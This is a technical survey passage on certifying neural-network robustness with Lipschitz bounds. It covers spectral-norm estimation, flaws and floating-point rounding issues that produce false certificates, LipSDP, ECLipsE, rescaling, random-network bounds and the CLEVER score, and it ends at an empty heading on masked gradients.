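A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If the network confidently calls a stop sign a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will do the same for every nearby image. Certified errors are common in practice. On HIGGS, a two-class dataset of particle collisions, Murray certified 82.9% of 500,000 test inputs at radius 0.1, but only 62.7% were both certified and correctly classified. About a fifth of the inputs therefore had a certificate for the wrong class.

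### Adversarial training and complete verification

Adversarial training is the best-known alternative. During training, an attack searches the ball around each example for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the network learns from the result. The search can miss the worst perturbation, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the trained network has no guarantee. Testing a network with attacks has the same weakness, because a failed attack doesn't rule out a harmful perturbation that the search missed. A successful attack does show that the safe radius is smaller than the perturbation it found.

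Attacks and certificates are most informative together, because certificates give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound. At radius 0.141, Murray's Lipschitz check certified 46.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, and attacks changed the prediction on at least 33.4%, leaving 20.5% undecided.

A complete verifier would settle those cases, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. That proof concerns whether a counterexample exists, which is the complement of the question in Wurm's co-NP-completeness result. Incomplete verifiers save time by solving a relaxed version of the problem, but they sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

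A Lipschitz certificate is incomplete too, but it needs only the scores from an ordinary forward pass and a comparison for each rival class. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor. GPUPoly, an incomplete verifier, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. Computing L took Murray another 5 to 91 seconds for each image model, but only once. (Randomized smoothing, which also certifies, needs many passes per input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.)

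The Lipschitz check is fast, but it usually returns a radius close to zero for a network trained without certification in mind. A verifier can still work on such a network. The networks in Murray's comparison had all been trained to keep their Lipschitz bounds small. On them, leaving rounding aside, the Lipschitz check reached a certified robust accuracy of 79.5% on Fashion-MNIST, against 49.4% for GPUPoly. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly did better, with 41.3% against 36.0%. GPUPoly had the easier task, because it covered only an l-infinity box that fits inside the l2 ball.

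### Bounding the spectral norm from the wrong side

A certifier is sound if no perturbation within the radius it certifies can change the predicted label. The formula for the radius divides by L, so overestimating L only makes the radius smaller than necessary, but underestimating it can make the certificate false. Most certifiers compute L from the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and the usual method for computing those norms underestimates them.

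That method, power iteration, starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v by WᵀWv, and returns the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. Each step turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. The spectral norm is the largest possible value of this ratio, so the result is too small if the iteration stops before converging. For example, the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 2. Power iteration starting from (1, 1) gives 1.458 before the first step and 1.996 after it. Dividing a margin by 1.458 instead of 2 would inflate the certified radius by 37%.

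Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares every singular value, so the largest one increasingly dominates the Frobenius norm. Taking a square root for each replacement undoes the squaring. For the same matrix, the bound is 2.062 at the start, 2.002 after one step and 2.000004 after two. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* that every step gives an upper bound, so it is safe to stop at any time.

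They also compared the two methods on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Gram iteration converged within 15 steps every time, while power iteration typically needed more than 2,000 and sometimes 5,000. Power iteration is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. In one layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, a published "upper bound" that relied on power iteration was 2.03, while the reference value was 2.05. The reference came from 100 steps of power iteration, so the true norm is, if anything, larger. These errors multiply across layers, so underestimating the norm of each of 20 layers by 1% would inflate the certified radius by about 22%.

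Gram iteration must form and store WᵀW, whereas power iteration only applies the layer to vectors. For convolutional layers, Delattre and colleagues assume circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges, but most networks pad with zeros.

Power iteration can also yield an upper bound if the program adds a correction for the remaining error. Tsuzuku and colleagues give a correction that is large enough with a probability of at least 1 − √(2/π), only about 20%, for a single random start. The program can raise this probability by using several independent starts and keeping the largest corrected value. With 21 starts, the chance that all of them fall short is below 1%.

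### Flaws in a reference certifier

A certificate can be false even when the theorem behind it is correct, because the program that computes it may contain mistakes. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the code that Klas Leino and colleagues released with their 2021 method for training certifiable networks, and found three ways to make it issue false certificates.

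The most damaging flaw was a bug in the power iteration. After each step the program rescales the vector to length 1, and the code first added 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹, so it shrinks at every step and the estimated norm shrinks with it. To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Halving a ReLU's input halves its output, so the two changes cancel and the network's predictions stay the same. The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the certifier had certified all 8,682.

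Another bug was that, when comparing the winning class with its rivals, the code excluded every class tied for the top score instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the program certified the input at every radius, although the input lay on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found some for all three image models they tried. Finally, with weights near 10⁻³⁸, about the smallest that the standard 32-bit number format handles at full precision, the computed Lipschitz constants rounded to zero, and the program again certified everything.

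Exploiting any of the three flaws requires malicious weights or inputs. On networks that Tobler and colleagues trained in good faith, the old program's figures were at most 0.3 percentage points higher than a sound certifier's. The flaws matter most to people who download a stranger's model and use the certifier to check the stranger's claims about it.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The program uses Gram iteration, computes with exact fractions, rounds square roots upwards and adds the error from every truncation to the bound. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. That network reached a certified robust accuracy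 of 36.0% at radius 0.141, compared with 78.1% for the best unverified result they cite, which used a more advanced network.

### Rounding inside the network

Exact fractions keep rounding errors out of the certifier, but the network still runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The 32-bit format, float32, keeps about seven significant digits. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Adding 1,000,000 to a score of either 0.29 or 0.30 and then subtracting it therefore gives 0.3125.

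Because of such jumps, two extremely close inputs can produce outputs that differ by a fixed amount, so a network in floating point has no useful finite Lipschitz constant. The slack in a typical Lipschitz bound does not always absorb these errors. Murray tested the three image models that Tobler and colleagues had certified, and found pairs of inputs that refuted the verified program's certificates at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over 8-bit images found no false certificate for any test image.

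An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and cancelled it with a bias in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and biases never affect a Lipschitz constant. In float32 it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified real-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. Making the same change to other networks let Murray refute 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, the latter being 7.9% of the certificates issued for CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

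No larger value of L can repair this, since the errors do not shrink with the distance between the inputs. A sound certifier has to bound them separately and subtract them from the margin. Murray's check certifies an input x at radius ε if, for every rival class,

computed margin − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0,

where L bounds the slope of the score difference in exact arithmetic. The computed margin at x can exceed the exact one by at most E_x. The exact margin falls by at most Lε on the way to a perturbed input, and rounding there can reduce the computed margin by at most E_ball. The last term must hold for every input in the ball, because the certifier cannot know which one an attacker will choose.

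The certifier finds these terms by tracking the error through the network. Each layer can amplify the error by slightly more than the layer's spectral norm, and adds new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks for overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the format, and issues no certificate unless it can rule this out. It rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and at the standard radii it certified nothing on the networks with the malicious biases.

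The table gives the certified robust accuracy (%) of six float32 networks. The last column is for a variant that also runs the network in float64, which is more precise, to measure the rounding error at x and the actual size of the numbers in each layer. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, used here in two versions with 62 and 47 classes.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Ignoring the network's rounding | Sound for float32 | Sound, with float64 measurements |
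|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.10 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.74 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.91 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.07 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.59 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

Accounting for rounding errors reduces certified robust accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where more than half of it disappears. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the allowance for perturbations grows with the radius. On CIFAR-10 the input norm is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture. Precision matters even more. Rounding eliminated no certificates in float64, while the certifier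 could certify nothing in the 16-bit format.

Murray also made it much faster to compute spectral norms soundly, by running Gram iteration in float64 and adding a proved bound on its rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with many hours using exact fractions. The norms from the two methods agreed to within a few parts in 10¹¹.

Other kinds of verifiers have the same problem. Murray recounts that Jia and Rinard had already obtained false certificates from complete verifiers by looking for inputs almost exactly ε from a decision boundary. GPUPoly can account for rounding, but its allowances accumulate at every multiplication. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's certified robust accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% in float32, even though Murray had deliberately undercounted its rounding errors.

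Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is Python code without such a proof. The theory assumes that the hardware rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can represent. Graphics processors often merge several operations into one or use special low-precision circuits, and Murray leaves those cases to future work.

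## How closely can the Lipschitz constant of a whole network be bounded?

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant keeps a certificate valid but shrinks its radius in proportion. Nobody knows a fast way to compute the true constant of a large network, so researchers look for upper bounds that are quick to compute and not much larger than the true value.

### Why multiplying the layers overshoots

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the product bound, which multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. Luo and colleagues prove that this product is a valid upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. For example, if one layer amplifies a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 5, the two together amplify it by at most a factor of 15. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, so under the l2 norm the product bound of a ReLU network is the product of the spectral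 norms of its weight matrices.

The product bound is exact only if the change one layer amplifies most comes out in the direction the next layer amplifies most. Suppose one matrix doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product bound is 4.

The same mismatch explains why the ramp network's product bound is twice its true constant. The first matrix turns x into (x, x), but the second, which subtracts one coordinate from the other, stretches most along (1, −1), perpendicular to (1, 1). The product bound uses only the activation's Lipschitz constant, which is 1 for both ReLU and the absolute value. With the absolute value, the bound of 2 would be exact, because |x| − |x − 1| has slope 2 between 0 and 1. But a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so the difference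 between two such slopes is at most 1.

The error can be much larger. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Since y is never negative, z is always 0 and the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. In published measurements on ordinary networks, the product bound was too large by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

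### An easier number to aim for

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the l2 Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer. For the l-infinity norm, Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within a constant factor is NP-hard. Exact algorithms exist, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

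Most methods therefore bound a different quantity, which *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) calls the formal global Lipschitz constant. By the chain rule, the gradient of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices with the neurons' slopes inserted between them. A neuron's slope is 1 if it is active and 0 if not. At a real input, the weights and biases determine which neurons are active, but the formal constant is the largest gradient norm when every slope can take any value from 0 to 1 independently. These choices include every pattern that a real input produces, so the formal constant is never smaller than the true one.

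For the ramp network, the formal gradient is the first neuron's slope minus the second's. It is at most 1, so the formal constant equals the true constant. If both hidden biases are changed to 0, the network becomes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − 0.5, which is constant, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. The formal constant is still 1, because its definition allows one neuron to be active while the other, identical neuron is not.

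Kuang and colleagues extend this to d neurons with alternating output weights of 1 and −1. The product bound is d and the formal constant is d/2, whatever the biases. The biases alone determine the true constant, which can be anything from 0 to d/2. In their dead-neuron example, the formal constant equals the product bound of a million because its definition allows both neurons to be active at once.

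Biases can also increase a network's Lipschitz constant, but they can never reduce it below that of the same network without biases. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) use this fact to obtain lower bounds in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. Very far from the origin, the biases are negligible next to the weighted inputs, so the network behaves like its bias-free version. The true constant therefore lies between the constant of the bias-free network and the formal constant.

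### LipSDP, step by step

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, improves on the product bound by using the fact that an activation's slope stays between 0 and 1. For a network with one hidden layer and a single score, let W be the first weight matrix, with rows w₁, …, wₙ, and let u be the row of output weights. For two inputs that differ by Δx, let Δzᵢ be the resulting change in the output of hidden neuron i.

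The input to neuron i changes by wᵢΔx. Because the slope is between 0 and 1, Δzᵢ lies somewhere between 0 and wᵢΔx. A single quadratic inequality expresses this:

Δzᵢ (wᵢΔx − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0.

The biases have disappeared, since they cancel when one input is subtracted from the other.

The goal is to prove that the score changes by at most √ζ times the length of Δx, or (uΔz)² ≤ ζ‖Δx‖². To do so, LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires

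ζ‖Δx‖² − (uΔz)² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢ Δzᵢ (wᵢΔx − Δzᵢ)

for all vectors Δx and Δz, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For combinations that it can produce, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the left-hand side is too, and the bound follows.

Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. This matrix has the block rows (ζI, −WᵀΛ) and (−ΛW, 2Λ − uᵀu), where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. Finding the smallest ζ for which suitable multipliers exist is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves in polynomial time.

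For the ramp network, multipliers of 1 and 1 prove a bound of exactly 1. The change in the score is Δs = Δz₁ − Δz₂, and expanding the brackets confirms that

(Δs)² = (Δx)² − (Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² − 2Δz₁(Δx − Δz₁) − 2Δz₂(Δx − Δz₂).

None of the three terms subtracted from (Δx)² can be negative, so |Δs| ≤ |Δx|.

A deeper network has one such inequality for every hidden neuron, and the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Each inequality links only neighbouring layers, so the non-zero blocks lie on the diagonal or next to it. The matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the LipSDP paper noted, according to *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026). Even the best ζ therefore need not give the true constant.

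Fazlyab and colleagues offered three variants. LipSDP-Neuron is the one described above. LipSDP-Layer is faster because it uses one multiplier per layer. LipSDP-Network, the most precise, adds constraints that couple different neurons. Patricia Pauli and colleagues later found a network for which LipSDP-Network returns a value below the true constant, so certificates based on it can be false, though the other two variants are sound. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) point out in *ECLipsE* that the same error invalidates all but one setting of Chordal-LipSDP, a faster version of LipSDP.

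The slope restriction is useful even without a semidefinite program. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) places a technique called loop transformation between the product bound and LipSDP. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder with a smaller Lipschitz constant. For ReLU, one such split is ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. If W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of a network with one hidden layer, its Lipschitz constant is then at most

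½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

This never exceeds the product bound. In the ramp network W₂W₁ is 0, so the result is half of 2, which is exactly right.

### How far off can LipSDP be?

For a network with one hidden layer and one score, Wang and colleagues reduced computing the formal constant to a problem that mathematicians had already studied. Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives one vector per neuron, and the gradient is the sum of the active neurons' vectors. The formal constant is therefore the length, in the dual norm, of the longest sum of any subset of these vectors. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ subsets.

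If each neuron were assigned −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, the length of the longest sum would be a mixed norm of the matrix A whose columns are these vectors. Wang and colleagues convert the 0-or-1 problem into this form by writing each value as (1 + t)/2, where t is −1 or 1, and adding one extra sign variable.

Squaring the l2 length produces products of signs, such as t₁t₂. They then relax the problem by replacing each sign with a vector of length 1 and each product with the dot product of two such vectors. Ordinary signs are the special case where all the vectors lie on one line, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original, and a semidefinite program can compute it. For the ramp network, the squared formal constant is the maximum of ¼(t₁ − t₂)², or ¼(2 − 2t₁t₂). The dot product of two unit vectors is at least −1, so the relaxed maximum is 1, and the program again returns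 the true constant.

Three neurons are enough for the relaxation to overshoot. Take incoming weights (1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1), with all outgoing weights equal to 1. The squared length of the gradient is

¼[(t₁ − t₂)² + (t₂ − t₃)² + (t₁ − t₃)²].

Among three signs, at least two agree, so the bracket is at most 8 and the formal constant is √2, or about 1.414. If unit vectors replace the signs, the three vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which raises the bracket to 9 and the bound to 1.5, compared with 3 for the product bound.

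Grothendieck's inequality (1956) limits how much this kind of relaxation can overshoot for any matrix. When l-infinity measures the perturbation, the relaxed value is at most K times the formal constant. Nobody knows the exact value of K, but it is below 1.783. Under l2, a related inequality gives a factor of √(π/2), about 1.253. Guaranteeing a better factor for the l2 mixed norm is NP-hard. The same is true for l-infinity if the unique games conjecture, an unproved assumption in complexity theory, holds.

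Wang and colleagues add that no comparable guarantee is likely for lp perturbations with p below 2. The exception is p = 1, where the formal constant is easy to compute exactly. Each row of A corresponds to one input coordinate. Summing the positive and negative entries of each row separately gives two totals per row, and the constant is the largest of these totals in absolute value.

They also found that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of their l2 relaxation, although its derivation looks different. Solving the relaxation means finding the worst slopes, and solving the dual means finding multipliers that prove nothing worse exists. Here both give the same value. LipSDP therefore overestimates the formal constant of a network with one hidden layer by at most 25.3%, a guarantee it previously lacked. Nobody has proved such a factor for deeper networks.

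### What the relaxation achieves on trained networks

To handle l-infinity perturbations in deeper networks, Wang and colleagues kept LipSDP's inequalities for the neurons and replaced the condition on the length of Δx with a separate limit on each of its coordinates. They tested the resulting tool, GeoLIP, on MNIST classifiers by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8. The table gives the l-infinity results. "Sampling" is the largest gradient norm found among 200,000 random inputs, a lower bound on the true constant. LiPopt is the polynomial method of Latorre and colleagues.

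| Hidden layers | Sampling | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 16 neurons | 175 | 185 | 259 | 579 |
| 1 layer of 256 neurons | 307 | 425 | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| 2 layers of 64 neurons | 312 | 529 | too slow | 9,024 |
| 6 layers of 64 neurons | 1,169 | 5,157 | too slow | 14 million |
| 7 layers of 64 neurons | 1,131 | 8,327 | too slow | 82 million |

For the network with 16 neurons, checking every activation pattern gave a formal constant of 175.24, which matched the sampled value, so GeoLIP's bound was 5.7% too high. With seven hidden layers, GeoLIP's bound was almost 10,000 times smaller than the product bound but 7 times the sampled value. Sampling may have missed the steepest inputs, so it is unknown how much of the factor of 7 is GeoLIP's error.

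The product bound was much tighter under l2. For the network with 256 neurons it was 35.7, compared with 18.6 from LipSDP and 14.6 from sampling. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why training with product bounds has worked for l2 perturbations but not for l-infinity ones. Their own l2 relaxation also gave 18.6, and took 4 seconds where LipSDP took 758, though timings depend heavily on the solver.

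They also warn against converting a bound from one norm to another, calling such conversions loose and not useful in practice. The l2 norm of a change to 784 pixels is at most 28 times its l-infinity norm, so multiplying an l2 bound by 28 gives a valid l-infinity bound. This conversion does not look so bad on their own figures, where it gives about 521 for the network with 256 neurons, which is worse than GeoLIP's 425 but about half of LiPopt's value.

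### Splitting the program by layer

LipSDP becomes too slow for deep networks because it solves for all the multipliers at once. With n hidden layers of m neurons, the computation grows as n⁴m⁴. Xu and Sivaranjani split the large matrix condition into a chain of small ones, one per layer. The chain holds exactly when the original condition does, so the split by itself does not loosen the bound.

Each layer gets its own way of measuring how far apart two activations are. If the outputs of layer k differ by Δz, their squared distance is ΔzᵀMₖΔz for some positive definite matrix Mₖ. At the input, M₀ is the identity, which gives ordinary distance. After that,

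Mₖ = Λₖ − ¼ ΛₖWₖ(Mₖ₋₁)⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

where Λₖ contains the layer's multipliers. With this choice, the slope restriction ensures that the distance between two inputs' activations never grows from one layer to the next. The last step compares the final distance with the ordinary change in the output. The product bound charges every layer for its worst direction, whereas Mₖ records which directions the earlier layers have actually stretched.

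The loss comes from choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program for each layer that includes the next layer's weights. ECLipsE-Fast leaves out the next layer's weights and computes a single multiplier with the formula λ = 2/‖Wₖ(Mₖ₋₁)⁻¹Wₖᵀ‖, so it needs no semidefinite program.

In the ramp network, a multiplier λ below 2 for both neurons gives the bound √(2/λ). ECLipsE-Fast sets λ = 1 and returns √2, while ECLipsE can push λ towards 2 and the bound towards 1. But if both output weights were 1, the true constant would be 2, and the best choice would be λ = 1, which gives exactly 2. No rule that ignores the next layer can choose λ well in both cases. Syed and Hu (2025) make this argument for networks in general in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. They show that the product bound and ECLipsE-Fast both amount to picking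 particular multipliers in LipSDP, and they derive several other formulas for the multipliers. All of these give valid bounds, so a program can compute several and keep the smallest.

Xu and Sivaranjani ran their methods on randomly generated networks with 80 neurons per layer, using a laptop and a 15-minute time limit. The table gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, and its computing time.

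| Layers | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.881 (0.05 s) | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.878 (125 s) |
| 50 | 0.670 (82 s) | 0.823 (0.09 s) | timed out | timed out |
| 100 | 0.557 (157 s) | 0.751 (0.14 s) | timed out | timed out |

Splitting the program lost almost no precision where a comparison was possible. Width is harder to handle than depth. ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the product bound.

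### How much does rescaling the neurons recover?

Some of the product bound's looseness comes from how the weights are scaled rather than from the function the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same, but it changes the spectral norms of the two weight matrices and usually their product. Rescaling with badly chosen factors can make the product bound arbitrarily large. LipSDP-Neuron returns the same value however the neurons are rescaled in this way, because its multipliers adjust to compensate.

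Kuang and colleagues asked how much of LipSDP's advantage comes from this alone. They trained an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, then used a standard optimiser to find the rescaling with the smallest product bound.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | negligible |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 s |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s |

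Rescaling recovered 54% of the gain in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues report that the remaining gap almost vanished for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, a common type that adjusts the step size for each weight. This is good evidence that the product bound is better than its reputation, at least for shallow networks under l2. They also train networks with the bound as a penalty. However, they did not compare rescaling with ECLipsE-Fast, which needs only one spectral norm per layer and would probably finish in well under a second.

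Rescaling cannot improve the ramp network's bound of 2, and only the slope restriction closes the gap between that bound and the true Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the two neurons by factors a and b changes the product to √(a² + b²) · √(1/a² + 1/b²), which reaches its minimum of 2 when a = b.

### Random networks and the limits of the formal constant

In Xu and Sivaranjani's deepest random network, ECLipsE's bound was 56% of the product bound. Both are upper bounds on the formal constant, which can itself be far larger than the true constant, so this ratio doesn't show that the product bound is within a factor of two of the truth. Dirksen and colleagues calculated how the true constant grows for random ReLU networks like those from which training usually starts. Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons and a single score. The weights are Gaussian, with variance 2/N in every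 layer but the last, so that each layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

They prove that if the biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, the true l2 constant is, with high probability, within a fixed factor of

√(d · ln(eL)).

The constant therefore hardly depends on depth. Going from 1 hidden layer to 20 only doubles this expression. Under the l-infinity norm, d replaces √d. When the biases are drawn at random from common distributions, the lower bound is the same, and the l2 upper bound is of order √d(√L + √ln N). Earlier upper bounds for deep networks with biases grew exponentially with L.

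The formal constant of the same networks, however, grows exponentially with depth. Its definition allows every slope to be 1, in which case the gradient is a product of random matrices. Each hidden layer then lengthens a typical vector by a factor of √2, so the formal constant is at least about √d · 2^(L/2). In the real network, about half of the neurons are inactive at any input, which cancels this growth. With 20 hidden layers, 2^(L/2) is 1,024, while √ln(eL) is about 2. LipSDP, ECLipsE and rescaling cannot remove this gap, because their bounds are never smaller than the formal constant.

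The theorem for zero biases requires a width of the order of dL⁶ ln(eL), far beyond any practical network with 20 layers, and it does not cover trained networks. But the cause of the gap applies more widely, because any method that ignores the biases has to allow for activation patterns that no input produces. Kuang and colleagues mention that in October 2026 Felix Biertümpfel and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by combining a semidefinite program with an exponential-time algorithm. It takes less computation to consider only inputs near a given point, where many neurons can be proved to stay active or stay inactive.

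## How can smoothness be measured around a single input?

A network is often much flatter around a given input than its global Lipschitz constant suggests. For the ramp network at x = 2, Hein and Andriushchenko's local theorem therefore certifies a radius of 1, twice the radius that the true global constant gives.

### Choosing the ball and the constant together

The theorem caps the certified radius at the radius of the ball, so a ball that is too small can certify a smaller radius than the global constant does. At x = 1.3, the global constant certifies a radius of 0.5, but a ball of radius 0.3 certifies only 0.3, even though the slope inside it is 0.

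A proof that the label is constant within distance ε of the input should use the Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius exactly ε. A smaller ball leaves out some of the perturbations, and enlarging the ball can raise the constant but not lower it. To find the largest certified radius, a program has to try several radii and keep the best result.

### Estimating the constant from below

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the slope at almost any input. A program can sample random inputs in the ball and record the largest gradient norm. Like the sampled values for whole networks, this maximum is only a lower bound, so it cannot support a certificate.

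An estimate based on slopes at random points can be far too low. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 0.001 and is flat elsewhere. Its local Lipschitz constant over a surrounding interval of length 2 is 1,000, but a random point has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing on the steep part. A thousand random points all miss it 61% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.

A program can also search for steep places by moving the input in whichever direction increases the gradient norm. In a ReLU network this search gets stuck at once, because the gradient is constant inside each linear region and small moves don't change its norm. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the input space into boxes and samples mostly from the high-priority ones. A box's priority is the largest gradient norm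 found there so far, plus a bonus that grows with the spread of its samples and shrinks as their number rises. The program halves the highest-priority box at increasingly long intervals. In the paper's tests, this method was more accurate than uniform sampling with the same number of evaluations.

On networks with 64 neurons per layer and a limit of 60 seconds, the sampling method handled up to 11 layers, LipSDP up to 9 and an exact method up to 3. Only LipSDP and the exact method can support a certificate. On one larger network, LipSDP's bound was at least 356% above the sampled estimate. The true value for that network is unknown, so sampling may account for some of the gap. LipSDP also bounds the global constant, not the local one.

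### CLEVER

Weng and colleagues used statistics to estimate how much steeper the network gets than the samples show. Their score, CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For predicted class c and rival class j, the score is

min { (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L̂, R },

where L̂ is an estimate of the largest gradient norm of f_c − f_j within distance R of x. The cap at R is the one in Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem. If the attacker may aim for any class, the score is the smallest one over all rivals.

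To find L̂, the program samples 1,024 random points in the ball and keeps the largest gradient norm, then repeats this 500 times. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of such maxima can approach only one of three families as the samples grow in number. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end a:

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^k ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

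They fit a, b and k to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood and use a as L̂. The fitted a is at least as large as every gradient norm in the sample, but it can still be below the true maximum.

CLEVER needs 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, but it works on networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A 1996 method applied the same theory to slopes between pairs of points. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, its scores averaged 9.9 before capping, although an attack succeeded with perturbations averaging 2.4. In hundreds of dimensions, the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is much smaller than the gradient norm.

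Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives average l2 results when the attacker targets the runner-up class.

| Network | CLEVER score | Perturbation found by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.123 | 0.188 |
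| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.599 | 0.262 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| MNIST, convolutional with capped ReLUs | 1.583 | 1.404 |

In the last three rows, the average score exceeds the average perturbation that fooled the network, so the score was too high for at least some images. Even on Inception-v3, the score exceeded the attack's perturbation for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, compared with at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks.

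Weng and colleagues found that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but a good fit is weak evidence about steep places that no sample reached. They sampled uniformly from a ball of radius 5. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, almost all of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface, so practically every l2 sample was about 5 away from the image. The attack on the network with one hidden layer succeeded at a distance of only 0.262, and this gap may explain why the score was so far off.

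### The dispute over masked gradients

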